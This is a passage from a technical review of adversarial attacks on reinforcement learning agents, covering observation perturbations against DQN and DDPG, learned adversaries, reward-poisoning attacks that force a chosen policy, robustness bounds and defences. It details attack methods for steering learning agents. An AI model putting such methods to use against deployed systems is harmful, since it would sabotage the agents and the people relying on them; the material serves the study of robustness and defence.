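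Trained DQN and DDPG agents are normally both deterministic, so they share this weakness. An attacker who knows the networks can compute exactly which action each observation will cause. However, the example allows far larger changes than a realistic budget would. When $B(s)$ is small, the attacker can only make a state look like another one close to it.

### Zhang and colleagues' bound and the added noise

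Zhang and colleagues also bound the loss from the worst attack. If $|r|_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value, they state that the loss is at most

$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] |r|_{\max}\;\|T\|_{\infty}.$$

The proof applies an existing result from constrained policy optimization, which limits how much two policies can differ in value when their action distributions are close, with the attacked policy as the second policy. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $|r|_{\max} = 1$, the constant multiplying the total variation distance is 19,802. The proof appears to omit a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ from its first term. Restoring it gives $2/(1-\gamma)^2$, or 20,000, which agrees with the largest value of Russo and Proutiere's bound. Since no attack can reduce the value by more than 200, the bound is informative only if the total variation distance is below about 0.01 in every state.

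Zhang and colleagues note that for DQN the distance is either 0 or 1. The bound therefore guarantees that an attack has no effect if the attacker can't change any action, and is useless otherwise. They conclude that training should aim to keep the top action unchanged within the attacker's budget, which is the action-gap condition again.

For DDPG, Zhang and colleagues recognise the problem that undermines Russo and Proutiere's inference, and call the total variation distance "malformed" in this case. They fix this by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the actor's output. The distributions of two noisy actions overlap, and when their centres are a small distance $d$ apart, the total variation distance between them is approximately proportional to $d/\sigma$. Zhang and colleagues give the constant as $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$, but it should be about 0.40 to be consistent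 with the proof of their main bound, which includes a factor of one half that this derivation omits.

The noise makes the bound finite and restores its dependence on how far the action moves, but the bound is still too large to be useful. For the actor $a = s$ and ε = 0.05, the action moves by 0.05. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the total variation distance is about 0.2 and the bound at $\gamma = 0.99$ is about 3,900. To bring it below 200, $\sigma$ would have to be about 2, which is as wide as the whole range of actions. In the one-step example, the noise also lowers the average reward by about $\sigma^2$, which is 0.01 for $\sigma = 0.1$, four times the loss from the attack.

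Strictly, the bound also describes the noisy agent, not the deterministic one that DDPG produces. Zhang and colleagues use it mainly to justify penalising large values of $\|\mu(s)-\mu(\bar{s})\|$ during training. The actor-sensitivity bound justifies the same penalty without any noise.

Later bounds follow the same pattern. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) starts from the bound by Zhang's team and assumes a Lipschitz policy network, so its bound on the loss depends on the distance between the true observation and the denoised version that the agent receives. For deterministic policies, the paper also adds Gaussian noise to the action. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2022) proves a tighter bound that replaces part of the constant with a quantity computed from the policy's values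 but keeps the total variation distance as a factor.

*Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) uses the square root of the KL divergence instead. This measure is even less suitable for comparing DQN with DDPG, because the KL divergence between two different deterministic actions is infinite.

### What can be guaranteed for trained networks

Bounds on total reward are loose partly because they must cover every task. Zhang and colleagues also compute guarantees for particular trained networks, one state at a time. They use convex relaxation, which replaces each nonlinear unit of a network with simpler upper and lower bounds. This gives a range that contains the network's output for every permitted observation.

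For DQN, the calculation can show that the action in a state will not change, in which case the reward and the next state don't change either. If it shows this for every step of an episode, it also guarantees the total reward from that starting point. For DDPG, it can only bound how far the action moves. Bounding the lost reward would also require bounds on the task's dynamics, which are rarely available.

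Even for DQN, total reward quickly becomes hard to guarantee when the action at some steps isn't guaranteed, because the number of possible action sequences multiplies with each such step. If the attacker can choose among three actions at each of 20 steps, a full check has to cover up to $3^{20}$ sequences, or about 3.5 billion.

The calculation gave no useful guarantee for ordinary agents of either kind. With an attack budget of 1/255 of the brightness range, it could not guarantee that any action of the standard DQN agents in Pong, Freeway or BankHeist would stay the same. For standard DDPG agents on simulated physics tasks, the width of the guaranteed range for each action was usually close to 2, the full distance from −1 to 1. Convex relaxation overestimates what an attacker can do, so these results don't prove that one could change every DQN action or move a DDPG actor from one limit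 to the other.

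## What each agent's own networks reveal to an attacker

Convex relaxation gives an outer limit on what any attacker could do, whereas an attack that halves an agent's reward shows that the worst case is at least that bad. A failed attack is inconclusive, because either the agent is robust or the attack was poor. How well an attack works depends largely on its objective, the quantity the attacker tries to raise or lower by altering the observation.

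DQN and DDPG networks give an attacker different information for designing an objective. A DQN agent's network estimates the return from every available action, so the attacker can estimate how much return the agent would lose by taking a different one. With a DDPG agent's actor, the attacker can calculate how far an altered observation will move the action, but estimating the lost return requires the critic, which the owner may have deleted after training.

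### Finding a gradient for DQN

Huang and colleagues get a usable gradient from DQN by attacking a softmax of its Q-values. With softmax weights $p_a = e^{Q_a}/\sum_b e^{Q_b}$ and $a^*$ as the agent's preferred action, the attacker raises the loss $-\log p_{a^*}$, whose gradient with respect to the observation is

$$\sum_{b \ne a^*} p_b\,\nabla\big(Q_b - Q_{a^*}\big).$$

Each term moves the observation towards a point where a rival action $b$ has a higher Q-value than $a^*$, and the weights $p_b$ are largest for the rivals with the highest Q-values. Suppose the mountain car is just short of the flag, with Q-values of −30 for pushing right, −31 for coasting and −38 for pushing left. The softmax weights are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.0002, so coasting counts about 1,100 times as much as pushing left in the gradient. If the attack succeeds, the agent will probably coast, which has a Q-value only one point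 below that of pushing right, while pushing left is eight points below.

The softmax also makes the attack depend on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 200 multiplies every Q-value by 200 without changing the agent's decisions. But a gap of 1 between Q-values becomes 200, and $e^{-200}$ is so small that single-precision arithmetic rounds it to zero. The computed gradient is then exactly zero, FGSM leaves the observation unchanged, and the agent appears immune. Dividing the Q-values by 200 before applying the softmax would restore the attack. Reward clipping makes this failure unlikely in Atari games, but many control tasks have large, unclipped rewards.

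### Lowering the best action or raising the worst

Pattanaik and colleagues argue that an attacker of a reinforcement learning agent should aim for the worst action, whereas in image classification any wrong label counts as a success. Their attack lowers the loss $-\log p_w$, where $w$ is the action with the lowest Q-value. In the example, this raises the Q-value of pushing left relative to the others until, if the budget allows, the agent pushes left.

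They prove that this loss is lowest at the observation where the worst action has its highest softmax weight. This follows directly from the definition of the loss, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will take that action. The agent always picks the action with the largest Q-value, so raising the weight of pushing left from 0.0002 to 0.3 doesn't change its choice if pushing right still has 0.5. Suppose the attacker's budget is large enough to close a Q-value gap of 3 between pushing right and coasting, but not a gap of 8 between pushing right and pushing left. Lowering the best action's value can then make the agent coast, while aiming for the worst action may leave it pushing right. The worst-action objective therefore suits large budgets better than small ones.

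The attacker may also be wrong about which action is worst. During training, an ε-greedy agent takes its lowest-valued action only when it explores at random, so its estimate of that action's value tends to be based on little data. Pattanaik and colleagues assume that the Q-values are close to optimal.

Their algorithm also checks its results. After computing the gradient's direction, it tries several random step lengths, looks up the action each would cause, and keeps the observation whose action has the lowest estimated value in the true state. In tests on Double DQN agents in MountainCar and in cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, it did more damage than Huang and colleagues' attack. But a search that added random noise and made the same check also beat that attack, as well as a version that followed the gradient without checking. The check therefore probably explains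 much of the advantage, and the experiment doesn't show how much the worst-action objective adds.

Random search is competitive here because the states have only two or four components. For a linear function of $d$ equally important inputs, one random sample typically moves the output $1/\sqrt{3d}$ times as far as FGSM does. That ratio is 41% for MountainCar's two inputs and 0.3% for an Atari agent's 28,224 pixels.

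### Following DDPG's critic through its actor

Against DDPG, the attacker can try to lower the critic's estimate. Zhang and colleagues write the objective as $Q(s,\mu(\bar{s}))$, the value in the true state $s$ of the action that the actor outputs when it receives the altered observation $\bar{s}$. By the chain rule, its gradient is

$$\nabla_{\bar{s}}\,Q(s,\mu(\bar{s})) = \nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu(\bar{s})}\;\nabla_{\bar{s}}\,\mu(\bar{s}).$$

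The attack on a DDPG agent works almost like the agent's own training, except that it changes the actor's input to lower the critic's estimate of the action's value, rather than changing the actor's weights to raise it.

Pattanaik and colleagues, who introduced the attack, computed the gradient of $Q(\bar{s},\mu(\bar{s}))$ instead. This gradient has an extra term that steers the attacker towards observations of bad situations, but these don't necessarily cause bad actions. In the one-step task where the reward is $1-(a-s)^2$ and the actor outputs $a=s$, the value $Q(\bar{s},\mu(\bar{s}))$ is 1 for every observation, so the gradient is zero everywhere even though altered observations harm the agent. Pattanaik and colleagues reduce the problem by checking candidate observations against the true state, but Zhang and colleagues found the corrected gradient more successful.

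Even the corrected gradient can vanish. If the actor's action is at the critic's peak, $\nabla_a Q$ is zero at the true observation, so a single FGSM step from there has no direction to follow. A small random displacement solves this because the gradient vanishes mainly at that starting point, whereas the gradient of DQN's argmax is zero almost everywhere.

A harder problem is the critic's accuracy. The critic learns from the replay buffer, which holds the states and actions the agent visited with its exploration noise. The attacker needs estimates for a different kind of pair, a familiar state combined with an action the agent would normally take somewhere else. If the car has almost always pushed right near the flag, the critic has had little data on pushing left there. The lowest of several noisy estimates also tends to be too low, just as the highest tends to be too high in DQN's target,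 so an attacker searching for a low value may choose an action that only appears to be bad.

This critic can also fail to reveal the actor's errors, because training moves the actor to the critic's peak. If that peak is in the wrong place, the actor is wrong too. In the earlier example, where the peak was 0.3 too high, moving the action up by 0.05 makes the agent lose 0.0325, while moving it down by the same amount makes it gain 0.0275. The critic rates both moves as equally harmful, so an attacker relying on it has an even chance of helping the agent.

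### Attacks that do not need the trained critic

Zhang and colleagues also object that the critic attack depends on a network the trained agent no longer uses. The attack doesn't work in the same form against PPO and TRPO, because their critics learn only the value of a state, $V(s)$. The team proposes two alternative attacks.

The maximal action difference attack (MAD) ignores value. Against DDPG, it searches for the permitted observation that maximises $\|\mu(\bar{s})-\mu(s)\|^2$, which requires only the actor. This function has zero gradient at the true observation, so the attacker adds random noise to each step. MAD maximises the shift in the action but ignores the slope and curvature that determine the resulting loss in the earlier bound for DDPG. This is ideal when every departure from the normal action is equally harmful. When the actor's output is already 0.3 too high, MAD is as likely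 as the critic attack to push it in the helpful direction.

The robust Sarsa attack trains a new critic. Sarsa is a relative of Q-learning whose target uses the action $a'$ that the agent actually took next, where Q-learning uses the best available one. It therefore estimates the Q-values of the target's own policy, which are the ones in the formula for the loss. The attacker runs the fixed agent, records its transitions and minimises

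$$\sum_i \big[r_i + \gamma Q(s'_i,a'_i) - Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat{a}\,\text{near}\,a_i}\big[Q(s_i,\hat{a}) - Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2.$$

The second sum, the "robust" part, penalises a critic whose estimate changes sharply when the action changes slightly. A deterministic agent takes only one action in each state, so the recorded transitions alone hardly constrain how value varies with the action, and the critic could fit them with arbitrary slopes. The penalty flattens these slopes, so any remaining slope must come largely from comparing similar states in which the agent acted differently.

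Zhang and colleagues ran all of these attacks on DDPG agents in five simulated physics tasks, where a lower reward for the agent means a stronger attack. The hybrid attack in the last column combines the Sarsa critic with the action difference.

| Task | No attack | Random noise | Trained critic | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 92 | 1000 |
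| Hopper | 3302 | 3086 | 2504 | 2745 | 606 | 2056 |
| Walker2d | 1870 | 1828 | 1301 | 1564 | 959 | 790 |
| Ant | 1487 | 1473 | 187 | 180 | 336 | 142 |
| Reacher | −4.4 | −8.7 | −24.4 | −27.7 | −21.7 | −27.9 |

In InvertedPendulum, four of the five attacks left the agent with a perfect score, and the fifth removed 91% of it. Testing with only the critic attack and MAD would have made this agent look completely robust. In Hopper, the agent lost 24% of its score when the attack used the trained critic and 82% when it used robust Sarsa. But the trained critic gave a stronger attack than robust Sarsa in Ant and Reacher, so using a new critic does not always strengthen the attack. Results in Walker2d varied so much between episodes that the ranking of attacks there is unreliable.

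One possible reason MAD failed in InvertedPendulum is that the largest change to a push doesn't necessarily send the cart the wrong way. If the pole leans right and the cart has to move right, the largest available change may be a harder push in the same direction, which the agent can correct a moment later.

The penalty in robust Sarsa made the attack much stronger in three of the tasks. Without it, the pendulum agent scored 1000 under attack instead of 92, Hopper 1362 instead of 606, and Ant 700 instead of 336. The penalty made almost no difference in Walker2d and weakened the attack slightly in Reacher. Zhang and colleagues tried several values of $\lambda$ for each agent and kept the most damaging, so these numbers also reflect tuning by the attacker.

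### Training the attacker by reinforcement learning

With all the objectives so far, the attacker chooses each alteration separately. Russo and Proutiere showed that the worst attack on a fixed agent is instead the solution to the attacker's own Markov decision process. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) turn this result into a practical attack in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. They use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to train a second neural network to minimise the agent's total reward. This network receives the true state and outputs a change to it, which the attacker cuts back to the permitted budget. The agent then acts on the altered observation.

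This learned attack treats the agent as part of the environment. It needs no gradient of the agent's networks, so it works despite DQN's argmax and without DDPG's critic. It can also find sequences of alterations that cause a bad outcome many steps later. On simulated Ant and HalfCheetah robots, the robust Sarsa attack made the agents stop moving, while the learned attack made them run backwards.

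The same method works against agents with no neural network. Zhang and Chen's team describe a grid in which the agent earns 1 for reaching a target and loses 1 for hitting a trap. They computed the agent's policy exactly, with the kind of table that Q-learning converges to. Although a table has no gradient for FGSM to follow, an attacker who could misreport the agent's position by one square made it hit a trap repeatedly.

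An attack is harder to learn when the attacker's network has to output more numbers. In MountainCar it outputs two per step, but for an Atari agent it would have to output 28,224. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, avoid this by splitting the attack into two parts. In their PA-AD attack, a component trained by reinforcement learning decides how the agent's action probabilities should change, and a gradient method then finds the alteration that pushes them as far as possible in that direction. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the learned component needs to output at most 18 numbers. Sun and colleagues prove that at least one optimal attack always pushes the policy as far as the budget permits in its chosen direction, so splitting the attack this way doesn't rule out the strongest attack.

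Unlike a black-box attack, PA-AD needs access to the agent's network to compute gradients. Neither PA-AD nor the black-box learned attack is guaranteed to find the worst case in practice, because both rely on neural networks that may train badly. A failed learned attack therefore doesn't prove that an agent is robust, though it is stronger evidence than a failed FGSM attack.

### Sampled actions and randomised policies

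Agents that sample their actions from a distribution cause another problem for the attacker. In *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that the usual PGD attack samples one action for the true observation and one for the altered observation, then tries to increase the squared difference between them. If the actions have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the alteration has shifted their mean by 0.05, the difference between two samples has a standard deviation of 0.42, more than eight times the shift. That difference has the same sign as the shift only about 55% of the time, so the attacker's steps are nearly random.

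Their attack, DAPGD, compares the whole distributions. It maximises the Bhattacharyya distance,

$$-\ln \int \sqrt{\pi(a|\bar{s})\,\pi(a|s)}\;da,$$

which is zero for identical distributions and grows as their overlap shrinks. They tested it on TRPO agents that drive a simulated car. In a task that rewards driving in a circle, 100 steps of PGD reduced the average reward from 42.1 to 40.9, while DAPGD reduced it to 33.5.

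The idea is similar to MAD. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means a distance $d$ apart, the Bhattacharyya distance is $d^2/(8\sigma^2)$ and the KL divergence, which MAD maximises for randomised policies, is $d^2/(2\sigma^2)$. The KL divergence is always four times the Bhattacharyya distance, so the same altered observation maximises both. The attacks can differ only when altering the observation also changes the spread of the actions.

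Duan and colleagues' criticism does not apply to attacks on DDPG, whose actor outputs a single action without sampling. The Bhattacharyya distance between two different deterministic actions is infinite, so it gives the attacker no direction to follow. The criticism does affect comparisons between DDPG and randomised agents such as PPO, TRPO and SAC. The same PGD attack on actions has an exact gradient against DDPG and a noisy one against TRPO, so TRPO may appear more robust only because the attacker's gradient was noisier.

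### When a weak attack looks like a robust agent

PGD with many steps should do at least as much damage as FGSM with one, so if it does less, that suggests the attack was poor. In Duan and colleagues' experiments, 50 steps of PGD did less damage than FGSM in all three tasks. Noisy gradients could explain this. If the direction of each step were random, 50 steps of the size they used would typically move a component by 0.055, about half the budget of 0.1, whereas FGSM uses the full budget in one step.

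*SAJA* (2025), which attacks teams of agents through both their observations and their actions, reports a PGD attack on observations that reduced the agents' reward less than random noise did, although a gradient attack should reduce it more. The PGD attack also moved the agents' actions less. Among the four attacks in that comparison that altered observations, those that moved the actions further did more damage, which supports MAD's objective for well-trained agents.

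Researchers have also used different attacks on the two families. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues ran five attacks on each DDPG agent and reported the lowest reward, but used only PGD on DQN. Zhang and Chen's team first tested their 2021 trained attack on continuous control tasks, where short lists of inputs make such training manageable. Researchers developed attacks on image-based agents mostly on Atari games, which have discrete actions. *SEBA* (2025) claims to be the first attack on image-based agents in continuous control. A difference in measured damage between DQN and DDPG may therefore reflect the attacks available for each kind of task.

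*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports that early defences based on keeping the policy consistent were not robust enough against stronger attacks. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites 2023 work by Korkmaz, which found that Atari agents trained to resist attack remained vulnerable to changes along directions that don't depend on the agent's policy. An attacker could therefore exploit these directions without seeing the agent's networks.

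## What the mathematics says about false rewards

During training, a false reward distorts the value estimates first, and the agent's actions change only if the distorted estimates favour different ones.

### How far false rewards can move a Q-table

Suppose an attacker changes each reward by at most $\Delta$, and always by the same amount for the same state and action. Q-learning then solves a slightly different task, in which a false reward $\tilde r$ replaces the true one. Its table settles at values $\tilde Q$ that satisfy

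$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\tilde r + \gamma \max_{a'} \tilde Q(s',a')\right].$$

Let $D$ be the largest difference between any entry of this table and the corresponding entry of $Q^*$. If no number in a list moves by more than $D$, the largest number can't move by more than $D$ either. Subtracting the true Bellman equation from the false one therefore gives $D \le \Delta + \gamma D$, so

$$D \le \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

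*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) proves this bound for agents that minimise costs instead of maximising rewards.

If the attacker keeps changing the falsification, the table may never settle. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, show that the bound still holds in the long run. Their proof compares the real learner with two hypothetical ones that pass through the same states and actions, one with $\Delta$ added to every reward and the other with $\Delta$ subtracted. All three tables start out equal, and each update keeps the real one between the other two. The hypothetical tables converge to $Q^* + \Delta/(1-\gamma)$ and $Q^* - \Delta/(1-\gamma)$, so the real table ends up between those limits. The proof requires the agent to keep visiting every state and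 action, and its step size to shrink at a suitable rate.

By the same reasoning as for altered observations, the greedy action is safe if

$$\Delta < \frac{(1-\gamma)\cdot\text{action gap}}{2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an action gap of 1, $\Delta$ must stay below 0.005. In MountainCar, where each step gives a reward of −1, that is half a percent of the reward.

This limit is often much lower than necessary. To reach it, the attacker would have to lower every reward that follows one action and raise every reward that follows the other. A single wrong push in MountainCar soon leads back to nearly the same states, so most false rewards affect the estimates for both actions. If two actions lead to exactly the same next state, only the immediate rewards can change the gap between them, and the limit rises from 0.005 to 0.5.

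### Which policies an attacker can force

Huang and Zhu also give the exact condition for making Q-learning adopt a particular policy $\pi^\dagger$. In terms of rewards, let $V^\dagger$ be the value of that policy calculated with the false rewards. The agent learns $\pi^\dagger$ if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tilde r(s,a) + \gamma V^\dagger(s')\right] < V^\dagger(s)$$

for every state $s$ and every action $a$ other than the one the attacker wants. In other words, departing from the target policy for one step and then returning to it must always look worse than following it throughout. For a fixed target, $V^\dagger$ depends linearly on the false rewards, so these are linear inequalities. An attacker who knows the transition probabilities can find the smallest sufficient falsification with standard optimisation software.

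An attacker can sometimes force a policy on the whole task by falsifying rewards in only some states. For example, a large false reward at the left end of a corridor can draw the agent left from every other position. But this reward can't affect a choice between two actions that lead to the same place, because it raises both Q-values equally. Huang and Zhu give a test, based on the transition probabilities and the discount factor, for when controlling the rewards in a few states is enough, whatever the true rewards are elsewhere.

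An attack that uses consistent false rewards doesn't have to be designed for a particular algorithm. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) bases its black-box attacks on the assumption that any good learner will find a nearly optimal policy for a stable task. If the false rewards define a stable task, the agent will learn a policy for that task instead of the real one. This reasoning applies to both DQN and DDPG.

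### How quickly an attack can work

Zhang, Ma and colleagues illustrate their thresholds with a chain of five positions. The agent moves left or right, each move costs 0.1, and reaching the goal at the right end earns 1. The attacker wants the agent to keep walking into the wall at the left end and to move right everywhere else. With $\gamma = 0.9$, moving right from the left end is better than walking into the wall by about 0.14.

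| Largest false reward $\Delta$ | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.0069 | Nothing lasting, since the agent eventually learns the correct policy |
| Above 0.132 | Force the target policy with a fixed falsification |
| 1 or more | Force it quickly with an adaptive attack |

The theory doesn't determine what happens when $\Delta$ is between 0.0069 and 0.132. The upper threshold is $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ times the lower one, a ratio of 19 in this task and 199 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so the theory leaves more cases open when the agent gives more weight to future rewards. In the experiments, attacks still succeeded at $\Delta = 0.1$.

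The fixed attack with a budget of $\Delta = 0.2$ took much longer to succeed than the adaptive attack with $\Delta = 1$. Over 100,000 steps, the agent's table disagreed with the target policy for an average of 9,430 steps under the fixed attack and 30.4 under the adaptive one. Some of this difference may be due to the adaptive attacker's larger budget rather than to adapting. Still, a larger budget helped the fixed attacks only slightly. At $\Delta = 0.1$, the adaptive attacks had no advantage over the fixed ones.

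A fixed attack is slow in this task because the policy it teaches sends the agent away from the left-hand end. The agent can then get there only through a run of random moves, and the expected time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the chain. The adaptive attacker reads the Q-table at every step. It first makes moving left attractive, and once the agent has learned to walk into the wall, it makes moving right attractive again everywhere else. Each false reward is just large enough to raise a table entry above the entries for the other actions or lower it below them.

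The agent in these tests had a step size of 0.9, so a single reward could replace most of an entry. At a step size of 0.1, the attacker would need a false reward nine times as large to move an entry by the same amount in one update. The adaptive attack's speed is therefore weak evidence of how quickly it would work on slower learners such as DQN and DDPG, whose networks change slightly with each batch. Adapting also doesn't lower the 0.0069 threshold, because the proof covers every attack that stays within $\Delta$.

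### A few very large false rewards

An attacker might instead falsify only a small fraction $p$ of the rewards, with no limit on their size. *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (Maity and Mitra, 2024) shows that ordinary Q-learning then converges to the Q-values for the average of all rewards, true and false. In the paper's example, moving left in one state earns $d$, moving right loses $d$, and the two actions have equally good prospects afterwards. With $d = 1$ and $p = 0.01$, the attacker can replace one reward in a hundred with −200 for moving left and +200 for moving right. The average rewards become −1.01 and 1.01, so the agent learns to move right. With larger false rewards, the attacker can make the error in the Q-values arbitrarily large.

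Reward clipping prevents this. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, the attacker in this example has to falsify more than half of them to reverse the preference. Clipping gives much less protection when the gap is small compared with the rewards. An attacker can still change a reward by 2, from 1 to −1, so falsifying 0.25% of rewards is enough to shift the average by 0.005, which is the limit of the guarantee for $\gamma = 0.99$ and a gap of 1. DDPG's standard update does not clip rewards.

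Maity and Mitra's own remedy replaces each new reward with a trimmed mean of all the rewards the agent has received for the same state and action. The algorithm splits these rewards in half and uses one half to set upper and lower cut-offs. In the other half, it moves any value outside the cut-offs to the nearer cut-off, then takes the average. With this change, the error grows with $\sqrt{p}/(1-\gamma)$ and with the size of the genuine rewards, but no longer depends on the size of the false ones.

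Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, prove that no algorithm can avoid an error of order $\sigma\sqrt{p}/(1-\gamma)$ when genuine rewards have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and an attacker corrupts a fraction $p$ of them. The attacker can disguise false rewards as rare genuine ones. With $\sigma = 1$ and $p = 0.01$, adding 10 to one reward in a hundred raises the average by 0.1, and a legitimate task could include the same occasional bonus. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an average error of 0.1 per step becomes an error of 10 in the Q-values.

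If the genuine rewards contain no noise, every genuine reward for a given state and action is the same number. The learner can recover that number exactly by taking the median of the rewards it receives for that state and action, as long as fewer than half are false. In MountainCar, the median would stay at −1.

The 2025 algorithm learns from a single run through the environment, while the 2024 version needed a fresh sample for every state and action at each step. However, the 2025 error bound also grows as the least-visited state-action pair becomes rarer. If that pair accounts for 0.1% of visits, the part of the bound due to false rewards is multiplied by 1,000. In *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, Maity and Mitra (2026) remove this factor by collecting a large batch of data before each update of the table. The improvement holds only if the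 attacker can choose the false values but not which rewards they replace.

The 2026 algorithm also tolerates false records of the next state. If an attacker falsifies a fraction $p$ of these records, the corresponding part of the error bound grows with $p/(1-\gamma)^2$. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from the size of the Q-values, since a false next state can replace a very low value with a very high one. The other comes from bootstrapping. At $p = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the expression equals 100, which is the largest possible Q-value when rewards don't exceed 1.

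These remedies depend on repeated visits to the same state and action. A DQN agent rarely sees the same screen with the same history, and a DDPG agent almost never repeats a real-valued action exactly. To use a trimmed mean, either agent would first have to decide which experiences are similar enough to group, and the guarantees don't cover the errors this grouping would introduce.

### How the max spreads a false bonus

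False increases and false decreases in action-value estimates affect the max in the Q-learning and DQN targets differently. Suppose the estimates in a state are 10, 9 and 9. If false rewards raise one of the 9s to 12, the maximum rises by 2, and the increase spreads to every state that leads there. If false penalties lower the same estimate to 6, the maximum stays at 10. Even lowering the best estimate from 10 to 7 reduces the maximum by only 1, because another action is still worth 9.

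The effects of false penalties can last longer than those of false rewards. After the attacker stops, an agent keeps choosing an action it overvalues, and the true rewards correct its estimate. An undervalued action gets few corrections because the agent rarely chooses it. An agent that picks at random among three actions 10% of the time will try the undervalued action on only about one in 30 visits to a state.

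An attacker can also exploit the max without changing the average reward, so checking that average would not reveal the attack. Random bonuses and penalties that cancel out still make the estimates noisy, and the max turns that noise into overestimates. In the earlier example with three equally good actions, the maximum was 0.5 too high on average. If the same errors persist in every state, the average overestimate $e$ satisfies $e = \gamma(e + 0.5)$, which gives 49.5 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The noise eventually averages out in a table with a shrinking step size, but some of it remains in a network that keeps training at a constant step size.

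Double DQN reduces the bias from independent errors, but it can't remove a false bonus that the attacker repeats. The network that selects the action learns the bonus from the replay buffer, and the target network copies it at the next refresh. TD3 uses the lower of two estimates, but this has the same limitation because both critics learn from the same false rewards.

### How a false reward reaches DDPG's actor

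If the attacker inflates the value of an action other than the one DDPG's target actor proposes, the critic's training target doesn't rise until the actor moves towards that action. The attack therefore has to change the critic and then the actor.

A false reward for one action also raises the critic's estimates for similar actions. After a false bonus for a force of 0.35, the critic will probably also overestimate forces of 0.34 and 0.36, because it estimates all their values with one smooth function. If the actor currently outputs 0.30, the critic's estimate now increases with force at that point, so training increases the force. The same bonus for 0.30 would raise the estimates on both sides and might not move the actor. To steer the actor, the attacker has to create a slope, for example by rewarding exploratory actions above the actor's current output and penalising those below it.

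In the one-step task from the analysis of observations, the true reward is $1-(a-s)^2$, and the attacker may now change each reward by up to 0.2. A simple attack adds $0.2a$ to the reward. This raises the action that the critic rates highest by 0.1, and the actor follows, losing 0.01 of true reward. A value-based agent that can choose only −1 or 1 changes its choice when $s$ is between −0.1 and 0, and also loses 0.01 on average.

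A carefully shaped attack affects the two designs differently. The attacker subtracts 0.2 from the reward for the best action and adds 0.2 to the reward for an action just under 0.63 away. Between these two actions, the false part of the reward rises slightly faster than the true reward falls. The actor therefore follows the critic's slope all the way to the wrong action, where it loses nearly 0.4 in true reward. The attacker can do this in almost every state.

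The same budget can change the two-action agent's choice only in the 10% of states where the action gap is below 0.4. A longer list of actions gives the attacker more opportunities because it contains more that are only slightly worse than the best. The table shows the largest average loss for agents that learn the false rewards perfectly.

| Agent | Average reward without attack | Largest average loss | Average reward under attack |
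|---|---|---|---|
| Two listed actions | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| Five listed actions | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Actor with a continuous action | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

This reverses the earlier result for altered observations, where the actor lost half as much as either value-based agent. A small change in the observation changes a well-trained actor's action only slightly, but a false reward can change which action the actor learns to treat as best. The actor's continuous range always includes an action that is as bad as the attacker can disguise within its budget, while a value-based agent's short list of actions may not.

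An agent that learns the false task perfectly loses at most $2\Delta$ in a one-step task, or $2\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ in a longer one. This is because the false rewards can make the true best policy look worse by at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ and another policy look better by at most the same amount. The limit is the same for both designs, but the actor in the example loses nearly that much in almost every state. A real DDPG agent may not lose as much, because its critic may smooth out the slope that the attacker carefully shaped.

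The two agents may also differ in how well they recover from false rewards. A DQN agent's random actions are drawn from its whole list of actions, so it occasionally tries the correct one even after learning a false preference. A DDPG agent explores by adding noise to the actor's current output, which keeps it close to that output. If the true reward has two separate peaks and the attacker has moved the actor to the lower one, the agent may never try an action near the higher one.

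### Adding the same amount to every reward

An attacker who adds a constant $c$ to every reward can change the Q-values greatly without changing any decision. In a task that never ends, each Q-value rises by $c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \cdots = c/(1-\gamma)$. This changes neither the order of the listed actions nor the slope that DDPG's actor follows. With $c = \Delta$, the attack shifts the Q-values by the most that the sensitivity bound allows, but a perfectly trained agent of either kind would behave as before.

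An error in Q-values can therefore overstate the harm. In the 2026 simulations by Maity and Mitra, the attacker replaced between 0.1% and 1% of rewards with −1,000,000 in a grid task with 100 states and $\gamma = 0.5$. At 0.1%, this lowers the average reward by about 1,000 and the Q-values by about 2,000, although the true Q-values can't exceed 20. The robust algorithm stayed close to the correct values, while ordinary Q-learning did not. But the average reduction was almost the same for every state and action, so it would barely change how the actions rank. Ordinary Q-learning could still choose badly, because a Q-value that has just been updated with a false reward falls far below the others.

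Xu and colleagues use a related attack as a baseline, adding a fixed amount to the reward at random steps, regardless of the state and action. They describe it as inefficient. On average, it shifts all rewards equally, so it uses much of its budget on changes that cancel out when the agent compares actions.

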